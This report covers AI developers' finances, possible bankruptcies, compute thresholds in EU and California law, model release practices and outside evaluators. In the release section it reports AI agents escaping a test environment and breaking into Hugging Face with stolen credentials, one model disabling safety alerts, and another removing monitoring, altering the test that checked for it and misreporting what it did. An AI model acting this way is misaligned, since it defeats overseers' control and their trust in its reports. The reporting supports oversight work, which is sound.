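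Google could keep training models through a crash because it pays for them with advertising revenue. It has begun to borrow for AI too, and Alphabet sold a rare 100-year bond in 2026, but its lenders can count on repayment from search ads. Google would still lose heavily on its Anthropic shares and on the data centres it is building for Anthropic. *钱”途未卜？* (Zhuo and Chen, 2026) cites the investor Steve Eisman, who warns that if either OpenAI or Anthropic struggled to meet its commitments, the damage could spread through the whole supply chain.

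### What railways and fibre left behind

In the 1840s, British investors bought railway shares for a small deposit and owed the rest whenever the company asked for it. As with compute commitments, the payments came due after investors' optimism had faded. Many investors had to sell other shares to pay, which pushed prices down further.

American telecommunications companies spent about $500 billion between 1996 and 2001, much of it borrowed, expecting internet traffic to grow faster than it did. Equipment makers lent their customers money to buy more equipment. Lucent, the largest American manufacturer, had promised up to $8.1 billion in such financing by 2000, and many of the borrowers went bankrupt.

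| | British railways, 1840s | American telecommunications, 1996–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | About 7% of national income in 1847 | About 1% of national income a year |
| Fall in share prices | About two-thirds, 1845 to 1850 | 78% for the Nasdaq, March 2000 to October 2002 |
| What companies built | About 6,200 miles of line, out of 9,500 authorised | More than 80 million miles of fibre |
| Who took it over | Larger railway companies | Creditors, foreign investors, surviving phone companies |

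The railways were useful almost at once, though most shareholders earned poor returns. Fibre took longer to become useful, and in 2001 companies were using less than 5% of the fibre they had laid. Global Crossing, which owned an undersea network, listed $22 billion of assets when it went bankrupt in January 2002. A Singaporean company then bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy that July with $41 billion of debt, and Verizon later bought the reorganised company for about $8.5 billion. The cheap capacity helped later internet businesses, including online video.

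AI chips won't stay useful that long. A railway line lasts for decades, and engineers can increase the capacity of old fibre by replacing the equipment at each end, but a chip may be uncompetitive within four to six years. According to figures Feeley cites, rents for Nvidia's H100 fell by about 57% between late 2023 and October 2025, even though AI use was growing quickly. The 2026 shortage has since made chips expensive to rent again.

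The rest of the data centre would keep more of its value than the chips. Feeley expects buyers in a crash to want sites with a working power supply and to treat the chips as old stock. The chips age fastest, and in Matsuoka's cost model they account for two-thirds of the price of a new data centre. The building and network account for the other third.

Used chips would still be a bargain for a while. Based on Matsuoka's figures, a new GB300 costs $2.75 an hour over four years. A one-year-old system bought for a quarter of its original price and run for three more years would cost about $1.20 an hour. Only companies with cash and electricity available when prices fell could benefit. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are the obvious candidates, so a collapse could quickly turn into consolidation.

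### What would happen to a failed developer

An American developer with a business worth saving would file for Chapter 11 bankruptcy. Creditors must then stop collecting debts while the managers keep the company running under court supervision. The company can also drop contracts it doesn't want. A cloud supplier expecting ten more years of payments would instead get a claim for damages, which would normally be paid after secured lenders' claims. If Anthropic failed, suppliers could lose much of the $900.9 billion it has promised to pay.

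A bankrupt developer's model weights would go to creditors or a buyer along with its other assets. The court would look mainly at whether the sale was fair to creditors. The US government can block a foreign buyer on national-security grounds, but no general rule requires an American buyer to show that it can protect the weights from theft or test them properly. Because weights are easy to copy, creditors might get more money by licensing them to five companies than by selling them to one. That would be good for competition but would make it harder to control who has the weights.

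Staff could leave immediately, and their shares would probably be worthless. American law restricts retention bonuses for senior insiders, who generally qualify only if they have a genuine offer from another employer. A rival could therefore hire the people who understand the model before the court approved a buyer for it.

Customer data has somewhat better protection. If a company has promised consumers that it won't pass on their personal information, a court can approve a sale that breaks the promise only after appointing a privacy ombudsman and considering the facts of the sale. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went through this process in 2025, several states objected, but the court approved a $305 million sale to a nonprofit that was led by the company's co-founder and promised to keep to the existing privacy policy. These rules cover information that identifies consumers, so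 they might not cover chat records with the names removed. Business customers would have to rely on their contracts.

Voluntary safety commitments are the least likely to survive. A buyer doesn't have to honour the failed company's policy on testing or release unless the sale agreement includes it. If creditors took over the company itself, they would normally cancel the old shares, which could end arrangements such as the voting powers of Anthropic's trust. Regulators can still enforce legal duties during bankruptcy. But California's frontier AI law, as enacted in 2025, applies to companies that have trained a frontier model or begun to, so a buyer that only runs one may not be covered.

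In 1986 the US Supreme Court ruled that a bankrupt company's trustee could not abandon a toxic waste site in breach of state safety laws. A regulator could cite this ruling to argue that dangerous model weights should be treated similarly, but no court has decided the question.

Deployed models would keep running as long as somebody paid for the chips. API customers would lose access when the service closed. A company with a licence to the weights could usually keep using them, though without updates. Open-weight models would keep working on other people's computers, but nobody would be responsible for fixing newly discovered problems.

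American regulators can take over a failing bank and keep deposits available, and they require the largest banks to plan for their own failure in advance. No agency has comparable powers over an AI developer.

### Whether a government would step in

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" would make it easier to finance chips. She soon retracted the remark. Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, promised "no federal bailout for AI" and said that if one frontier developer failed, others would take its place.

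Promises like these are easy to make in a boom. The same administration had bought about 10% of the chipmaker Intel three months earlier. By the second half of 2026 central bankers were worried about AI debt, and Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, said it was important to assess whether the industry was becoming too big to fail.

The economic argument for a rescue has become stronger as the industry has grown. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal put AI investment at 3.6% of US economic output, over three times the share for the internet build-out. If AI investment halved, spending would fall directly by 1.8% of output, although part of that loss would fall on foreign suppliers of chips and equipment. Eisman thinks trouble with this investment would probably cause a US recession.

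But a rescue would reward the companies and lenders that took the biggest risks, and put competitors that ordered more carefully at a disadvantage. It could also be expensive. The US government put about $50 billion into General Motors after the 2008 crisis and lost about $11 billion of it. Sacks' point about competitors is good if a single developer fails, but weaker if all developers lose their funding at once.

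A government could keep a failed developer's model running and its weights secure for six months without bailing out the shareholders. That would give hospitals, companies and government departments time to move to another supplier. The case for such temporary support is much stronger than the case for protecting investors.

### Whether a collapse would make AI safer

Less money would mean smaller training runs, so some people who fear dangerous AI might welcome a crash, but it might not delay larger runs for long. At the growth rates Epoch AI measured, the largest run would grow 25-fold in two years. If spending stayed flat for those two years, better chips alone would still let it grow 2.25-fold, leaving it about 18 months behind the old pace. If a glut of used chips also halved the price of compute, the delay would be about 13 months. A lasting fall in spending would slow AI progress more,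 while better training methods would speed it up.

Safety research could be cut sooner, because much of it brings in no revenue. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after promising the team a fifth of the compute it had secured, even though the company was growing quickly. This is only one case, and developers would keep some safety work because customers want reliable models. But a company close to bankruptcy also has a strong reason to release a model early.

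Cheap compute would meanwhile help others continue. The buyers would include universities and safety researchers, who can rarely afford large experiments today, and companies with weaker safeguards than the developer that failed. A collapse would probably provide some extra time, but much of it could be wasted because the people and records needed to use it well would be scattered.

### What companies and regulators can prepare

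Besides staggering their leases, developers can keep enough cash to cover the notice periods. They can also write a wind-down plan that names who controls the weights, sets aside several months' pay for security and safety staff, and explains how customers will get their data back. The pay money should sit in a separate trust that creditors can't easily reach, and the developer has to set up the trust while the company is still healthy. Customers with important systems can test a second model regularly, since they may have only weeks to switch.

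Regulators first need to know who owes what to whom. Faisal reports that senators have introduced a bill to make companies disclose AI funding deals. The bill would be most useful if it also covered guarantees, cancellation rights and leases that haven't started. Legislators could then require the largest developers to file wind-down plans, as banks do, and make anyone who buys frontier weights take on the seller's safety duties. A safety regulator also needs the right to be heard in bankruptcy court before a sale, because an auction can be over in a few weeks and nobody can recall weights that have gone to the wrong buyer.

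## How changes in training alter costs, entry and legal thresholds

Until about 2024, developers improved their models mainly by making the first stage of training bigger. They now also spend heavily on later stages and on letting a finished model work longer on each task. This changes what a newcomer has to pay for and makes training compute a poorer guide to which models need legal oversight.

### Three ways to use compute

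Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses huge amounts of text. Investors liked it because the results were fairly predictable. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, describes "scaling laws", which let developers estimate how much adding data and compute will reduce a model's prediction errors. But the supply of text is limited. Caputo cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of text. Leading models were then using about 15 trillion for training.

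In reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Much of the work is generating attempts, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Denain and Wu assumed that chips reach 15 to 35% of their theoretical speed in pretraining and 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, the same number of calculations costs twice as much in reinforcement learning as in pretraining.

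Developers can also use more compute after training. A model can reason at length before answering, or a team of agents can divide up a job. At $20 per million tokens, a 2,000-token answer costs 4 cents, while a job split among ten agents that each use two million tokens costs $400.

### How the balance has shifted

OpenAI used most of its compute for research and training in 2024, but split it about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI. At Anthropic, by contrast, inference fell from about 40% of compute spending in 2025, by Epoch AI's figures, to less than a third in the first half of 2026.

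These categories hide part of the change, because research now includes a lot of inference, both for reinforcement learning and for the agents that researchers use. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, was doubling about every month.

The largest training runs have grown less steadily. OpenAI had previously used about 100 times more training compute with each full generation, but GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected growth to resume. In mid-2026, according to Epoch AI, the largest known run was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, though that model dated from July 2025. Either growth had paused or developers had stopped disclosing their biggest runs.

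Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, largely because of newer chips. Demand may still outrun supply, and Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the best models and push everyday users towards smaller ones.

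### What this does to newcomers

| Use of compute | Cost of entry | Benefit of having many users | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | High | More sales to spread the cost over | One-time, for each model |
| Reinforcement learning | Lower, if the newcomer starts from open weights | Users' work shows which tasks to train on | One-time, but often repeated |
| Longer reasoning and agent teams | Low | Spare chips at quiet times | Running |

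Reinforcement learning helps a newcomer that wants a model that is very good at one kind of work. The newcomer can start from an open-weight model and spend its money on training it on tasks that can be scored reliably. The method helps less if the newcomer wants to match the leaders at everything, because they can put far more compute into it.

Longer reasoning lets a small developer avoid a large training bill before its first sale. Suppose $1 billion of extra training would improve a model as much as longer reasoning that adds $2 to the cost of each million tokens sold. A developer that sells 50 trillion tokens would pay $100 million for the reasoning, so it should skip the extra training. One that sells 5 quadrillion would pay $10 billion, so it should pay for the training instead, which comes to 20 cents per million tokens. The small developer can match the large one's quality, but at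 the same price it earns $1.80 less per million tokens.

Running costs also fall when sales fall, which makes a slump easier to survive. A developer loses that protection if it has committed years in advance to paying for chips, as Anthropic has.

Large developers have another advantage because they can use the chips that serve customers to train models when demand is low. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). If a developer needs 100,000 chips at its busiest hour but only 60,000 on average, it has an average of 40,000 left over for research, while a laboratory without customers has to rent all its research chips.

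### Would a limit to pretraining crowd the frontier?

Caputo argued in early 2025 that pretraining might be near its limit, which could let many new companies reach the frontier. If bigger runs stopped producing better general models, the leaders would stall at this "pretraining frontier" and followers would catch up. The leaders would need fewer of the scarce chips used for giant runs, and chips would keep improving, so reaching the same level would get cheaper. Researchers would leave the leading companies to try their own ideas. Large companies would find it harder to justify investing billions in one developer, because nobody could predict where the next breakthrough would come from. Venture capital funds might instead make smaller investments in many developers.

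Caputo also explained how the large companies could keep their lead. They could use more compute for each answer, have existing models write training data for new ones, or automate research so that more compute reliably produced more discoveries. In each case the company with the most chips would still have an advantage.

This second account has held up better. General progress didn't stall. The best score on Epoch AI's index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Chips became scarcer, so newcomers never got the cheap compute that Caputo's first account depends on. Anthropic's compute spending was still growing fourfold a year in November 2026, according to Epoch AI.

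Some of this crowding happened anyway, for other reasons. Venture investors have put billions into new laboratories, and several open-weight developers trail the leaders by only months. But the new laboratories raised their money during a boom, and the open-weight developers caught up partly by learning from leaders that were still advancing. Caputo's first account would become more plausible if progress stalled after new chip and memory factories had ended the shortage. Recent gains have also been strongest in programming and mathematics, so progress could still reach a limit in areas where answers are harder to check.

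### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union and California both decide which models need extra oversight partly by training compute, measured in operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). A common approximation is six operations per training token for each weight the model uses. A model that uses a trillion weights and trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³), or 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. At the midpoints of Denain and Wu's assumptions about chip rents and efficiency in 2025, 10²⁵ operations of pretraining cost about $25 million, and 10²⁶ about $250 million.

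The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) says that a developer must notify it within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass this threshold, which may be before training ends because companies plan their compute in advance. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer can argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

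The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt the developer from these duties. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

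The EU's threshold is now very low for a frontier model, since Grok 4 was trained with about 50 times as much compute. In 2025 France and Germany pushed for a higher figure to spare local companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The Commission included a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). As of April 2026 it hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

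California's law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A 2023 US executive order used the same figure until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) creates two levels of duty:

- A "frontier developer", which has trained or begun to train a model above the threshold, must publish basic facts about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.
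- A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. It must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its own internal use of its models.

Neither threshold counts the compute a model uses once it is on sale, so a developer can make its product much more capable with longer reasoning or teams of agents without getting closer to either threshold. Both laws count the operations used in reinforcement learning, but a dollar spent on reinforcement learning buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on pretraining. A developer that moves a fixed budget from pretraining to reinforcement learning will therefore report less compute, even if its model improves more.

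### Two developers with the same compute

Suppose two companies each use 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, the first to train a new model and the second to further train another company's open-weight model. Each company sells its model in California and the EU.

The first company is over both thresholds. For the second, the EU threshold depends on how much compute the original model took to train. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 10²⁶ operations, the limit is about 3.3 × 10²⁵ and the second company is well over it. If the original took 5 × 10²⁶, the limit is about 1.7 × 10²⁶ and the company is under it.

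| | New model | Further training of a model that took 10²⁶ | Further training of a model that took 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a new model in the EU? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Frontier developer in California? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large frontier developer in California? | If revenue is above $500 million | If revenue is above $500 million | If revenue is above $500 million |

The EU rule therefore favours companies that build on the largest models, which seems backwards. The exemption would be rare today, because it requires an open-weight model that took at least 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train. If the second company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it must use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a systemic-risk model, according to Freshfields, and it would again be covered. The Commission limits a covered company's documentation duties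 to its changes and the new training data.

Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that further training by a model's original developer never creates a new model, so the developer's existing duties continue. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the AI Act differently.

California covers the second company because its own 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations exceed the threshold, regardless of how much compute the original model took. If the company had used only 9 × 10²⁵ operations, it probably wouldn't count as a frontier developer. The finished model would still be a frontier model, since the law adds the original training to later changes, but a company's status as a developer depends on the compute it used itself. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have closed this gap with a separate threshold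 of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning a covered model, according to a California Assembly analysis.

### Regulating the company instead

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that the law should regulate frontier companies rather than individual models. As training gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more small firms. Developers also change their models almost weekly, and future models may learn continuously, so it could become hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. Rules for a company could cover its security and research practices and all its models, including those it never releases.

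The law would then need a test for which companies to cover. One option is spending on research compute, which would also count the experiments that thresholds leave out. A limit of $1 billion a year would have covered OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025, but not Z.ai in the year to mid-2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was only months behind the leaders in cybersecurity in 2026, though the company has probably spent more since mid-2025. Legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks.

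A revenue test has a worse gap, because a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could train a model above 10²⁶ operations and use it only for its own research. Under SB 53, the laboratory would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it wouldn't have to report on the risks of internal use.

SB 53's revenue test adds up the revenue of companies under common control, so Grok's developer can't avoid it by being a small division of SpaceX. But the test doesn't count the revenue of investors without control, so several rich companies could each take a minority stake in a new laboratory without adding to its total.

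Revenue from the previous calendar year is also a poor guide to a developer's current size when sales change quickly. A developer that earned $600 million in 2027 and $400 million in 2028 would lose its large status on 1 January 2029 while still selling the same models. It could then drop its risk plan just when it was short of money. A company whose revenue rose from $100 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 wouldn't become large until 2028.

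Lawmakers could keep a company covered through a slump by extending its status for three years after it last met the test. They could also let either revenue or research spending trigger the duties, which would bring in laboratories without products. Covering a small company with a strong model would still require a test of what the model can do. The EU has a similar option, since it can designate models below its threshold. But a developer can't run capability tests until it has trained the model, so compute is still useful as an early warning, even if it shouldn't decide the heaviest duties.

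By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions in SB 53. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this.

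## How developers release, test and withhold models

A regulator can infer from training compute that a powerful model exists, but not who is using it. Once training ends, the developer decides who can use the model. It can keep the model for its own staff, offer it to selected customers, sell access to everyone or publish the weights. One model may go through several of these stages.

| Choice | Who gains | What outsiders can observe | Cost to the developer |
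|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | Very little, unless the company reports it or lets evaluators in | All sales of the model |
| Selected customers | Those customers | What they and the developer choose to report | Most of the possible sales, and the work of checking customers |
| General sale | Anyone who pays | How the model behaves, but not its weights or training | Chips to serve it, and the risk of misuse and distillation |
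| Published weights | Anyone with enough chips, including rivals | The weights, which researchers can study and alter | Sales lost to others who run the model, and no way to recall it |

Suppose a model would earn $500 million a month above the cost of serving it if sold to everyone, and $100 million if sold only to selected customers. Restricting it to those customers for two months would cost the developer $800 million. Internal use alone isn't a reason to accept that loss, because a developer can use a model and sell it at the same time. It has to choose between the two only if it is short of chips, worries about what customers would do with the model, or doesn't want rivals to copy it.

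### Models at work before release

Outside testing used to happen mainly before a model's launch. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), the company said the testers of its o3 model included the American and British AI safety institutes and three independent laboratories.

Such tests can miss dangers that arise inside the company. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They were looking for information they needed for a task. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour,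 adds that many risks depend on a company's own controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent.

OpenAI disclosed two smaller incidents in October, according to Huxiu. While helping a researcher repair an internal test, GPT-6.1 Sol interpreted an instruction not to send Slack messages as also applying to safety alerts, and switched the alerts off. Three days later, GPT-6 Astra removed part of a monitoring system and changed the test that checked for it. It then gave a user an inaccurate account of what it had done. OpenAI had no satisfactory explanation, and neither incident proves that a model was trying to escape oversight.

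METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was an early attempt to examine this kind of risk without waiting for a launch. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the raw reasoning those models write before answering. METR then assessed the danger from agents that the four companies were using internally.

### Mythos and restricted release

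Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview by late February 2026, about six weeks before the company announced it. Because Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, Anthropic didn't put it on general sale when it announced the model. It first offered Mythos to companies that maintain widely used software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic has restricted later Mythos models too, while selling its Fable models to everyone.

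The selected organisations' head start was useful but lasted only about six months. By mid-October anyone could download GLM-5.3, which scored only slightly below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cybersecurity tests. Smaller companies without access had to rely on their suppliers to fix the flaws.

### Who publishes weights

Developers have moved both toward and away from publishing model weights. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Meta had done more than any other large American company to popularise open weights, but it withheld those of Muse Spark in April 2026. Amazon has published the weights of Ergo but not those of Nova. In China, where most leading developers publish weights, Alibaba sold Qwen3-Max, its largest model of September 2025, only as a service.

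A developer that is behind has less to lose by giving a model away, since fewer customers would have paid for it. This fits Ergo, and also gpt-oss, which was weaker than the models OpenAI was selling. It doesn't fit Meta, which closed its best model while still trying to catch up.

A company that publishes its models' weights may disclose little else. The latest Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities published in December 2025, scores thirteen companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their data, labour, compute, testing and the use of their models. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta publish weights but were fairly opaque.

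The average fell partly because the researchers added harder indicators and new companies. The index also measures disclosure, not safety, so a company could score well by fully describing a dangerous practice. Still, the gaps in disclosure are real, and companies disclosed least about training data, training compute and what happens once people use their models.

### Looser promises, wider scope

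A safety framework is a document in which a developer describes the dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. That September, Google DeepMind revised its own to extend some safety reviews to large-scale use inside the company.

Anthropic once promised to hold back a model, or stop training it, if safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with regular risk reports and a public roadmap, and separated what it would do alone from what it wanted the whole industry to do. Huxiu reports that Anthropic added two targets to the roadmap on 19 October. One is a policy proposal on outside evaluators, due by 15 December. The other, due by 15 January 2027, is either a proposal on the speed of AI research or an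 explanation of why Anthropic has none.

The frameworks now cover more of what happens before release, but their promises are less binding. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that developers' safety claims are also too imprecise to verify or disprove. She would prefer that outside groups investigate specific questions and publish their evidence. Rival companies, which can rarely discuss safety methods in private, could then copy the ones that work. Other scientists could also distinguish good evaluators from those who go easy on developers.

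OpenAI has also made its rules for models more general. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, including honesty and human agency. It also removed much of the detailed style guidance. OpenAI argued in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Outsiders will find it harder to show that a model has broken a broad principle than a specific rule, though the change may be right for the models.

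### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. The arrangements that followed differ a lot.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November | 13 November |
| Size and length | Six staff, ongoing | Six staff, four months | Six weeks from early December |
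| Subject | Risk across the company | Whether models undermine their own controls | OpenAI's internal tests of model behaviour |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can redact set categories of information | Apollo can explain the limits on its work | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions. METR's staff have tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it decides which material falls into the categories it may redact.

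In its November assessment of research speed at Anthropic, METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks readers of its earlier report on the Hugging Face incident could judge the evidence about as well as she could. Evidence is probably easier to publish after an accident than when it describes methods a rival would like to copy.

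OpenAI's terms are tighter. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff will see at least one internal-only model but can publish results only about released models. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

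Assessors also have difficulty talking to OpenAI's staff. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantial conversation. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

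Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the team's questions, including whether training rewards models for undermining controls and whether the models' written reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI's limits on Apollo's access may prevent a clear answer, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to start the programme, but concludes, correctly on the published terms, that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

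Some critics doubt that even Anthropic's version is worth much. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access, and some of its people, as METR acknowledges, have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also lacks the legal powers of a bank examiner, which is the comparison Anthropic likes.

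Gyges wrote in September, before METR's assessment came out, and the assessment is partly a reply. METR had read both versions of Anthropic's August report, so the public learned that Anthropic was less sure in the private version that the research speed-up was below twofold. It added that an overall speed-up above twofold "seems plausible", according to Brinsa. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, though it thought they might have crossed the early-warning threshold. Separately, in 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses, according to METR. An evaluator without legal powers can therefore correct a company in public but can't make it change anything, and Gyges is right that the company can end the arrangement.

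### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of what they had done.

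ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives the researchers' account. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also warned that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

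Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages and the policies. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees now have cause to be careful with evaluators, who depend on what employees tell them. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company, but private evaluators aren't among the recipients it lists.

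### Why practice changed

Commercial rivalry explains much of the secrecy and why no company wants to slow down alone. Altman told staff in October that OpenAI couldn't give up its competitive position while it waited for others to agree, according to Huxiu, citing The Information. But rivalry can also raise standards, as when Altman made his pledge in response to Anthropic's.

Fear of misuse best explains why Anthropic limited access to Mythos. If Anthropic had only wanted to ration a scarce product, it could have charged more. Instead it chose customers who could fix software. Z.ai made a similar choice when it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3.

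**Scarce compute** probably helped delay a wider release. Anthropic was limiting customers' use of Claude in spring 2026, leased Colossus 1 in May and put Fable 5 on sale in June, which is the order one would expect if a lack of chips had been the constraint. This is only one case, though, and a chip shortage can't explain why developers redact reports.

**Legal duties** explain some of the documents, such as the risk plans and summaries that California's SB 53 requires. But METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, before the law took effect, and neither California nor the EU requires developers to give evaluators desks. In a voluntary White House accord, companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its programme as fulfilling that accord and doesn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

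Of the possible influences on developer practice, share listings have the weakest support. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's prospectus played down the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. But Anthropic widened METR's access less than two weeks before publishing the prospectus, while OpenAI, which doesn't expect to list until 2027, offered METR less access. Listing may still change developers' behaviour later, because shareholders will see in quarterly results what a delayed model costs.

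The July break-in seems to have mattered more than any of these for the evaluators. Both companies made their pledges within about two months of it, and both reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety.

### Does practice follow market structure?

If market structure determined practice, one would expect something like this:

| | Close rivalry | One dominant developer | A slump |
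|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Fast, with short tests | The best model can stay inside for months | Anything that sells goes on sale early |
| Weights | Followers publish, leaders don't | The leader has no reason to publish | Fewer free models, more licences sold for cash |
| Outside evaluators | Companies match each other's offers but guard their methods | Plenty of time for tests, but no rival to compare with | Smaller budgets and fewer staff to interview |

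The industry in 2026 is closest to the first column, but only some of its practice fits. Anthropic withheld Mythos from most customers while rivals were only months behind, which a simple account of competition wouldn't predict. Anthropic and OpenAI face nearly the same market, yet gave evaluators very different access. Market structure seems to affect how much business a company loses by being cautious, while leaving it some choice about whether to accept that loss. A dominant developer would lose less, but nobody could count on it to be cautious. In a slump, a company could be unable to afford the lost business.

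### When release comes too late

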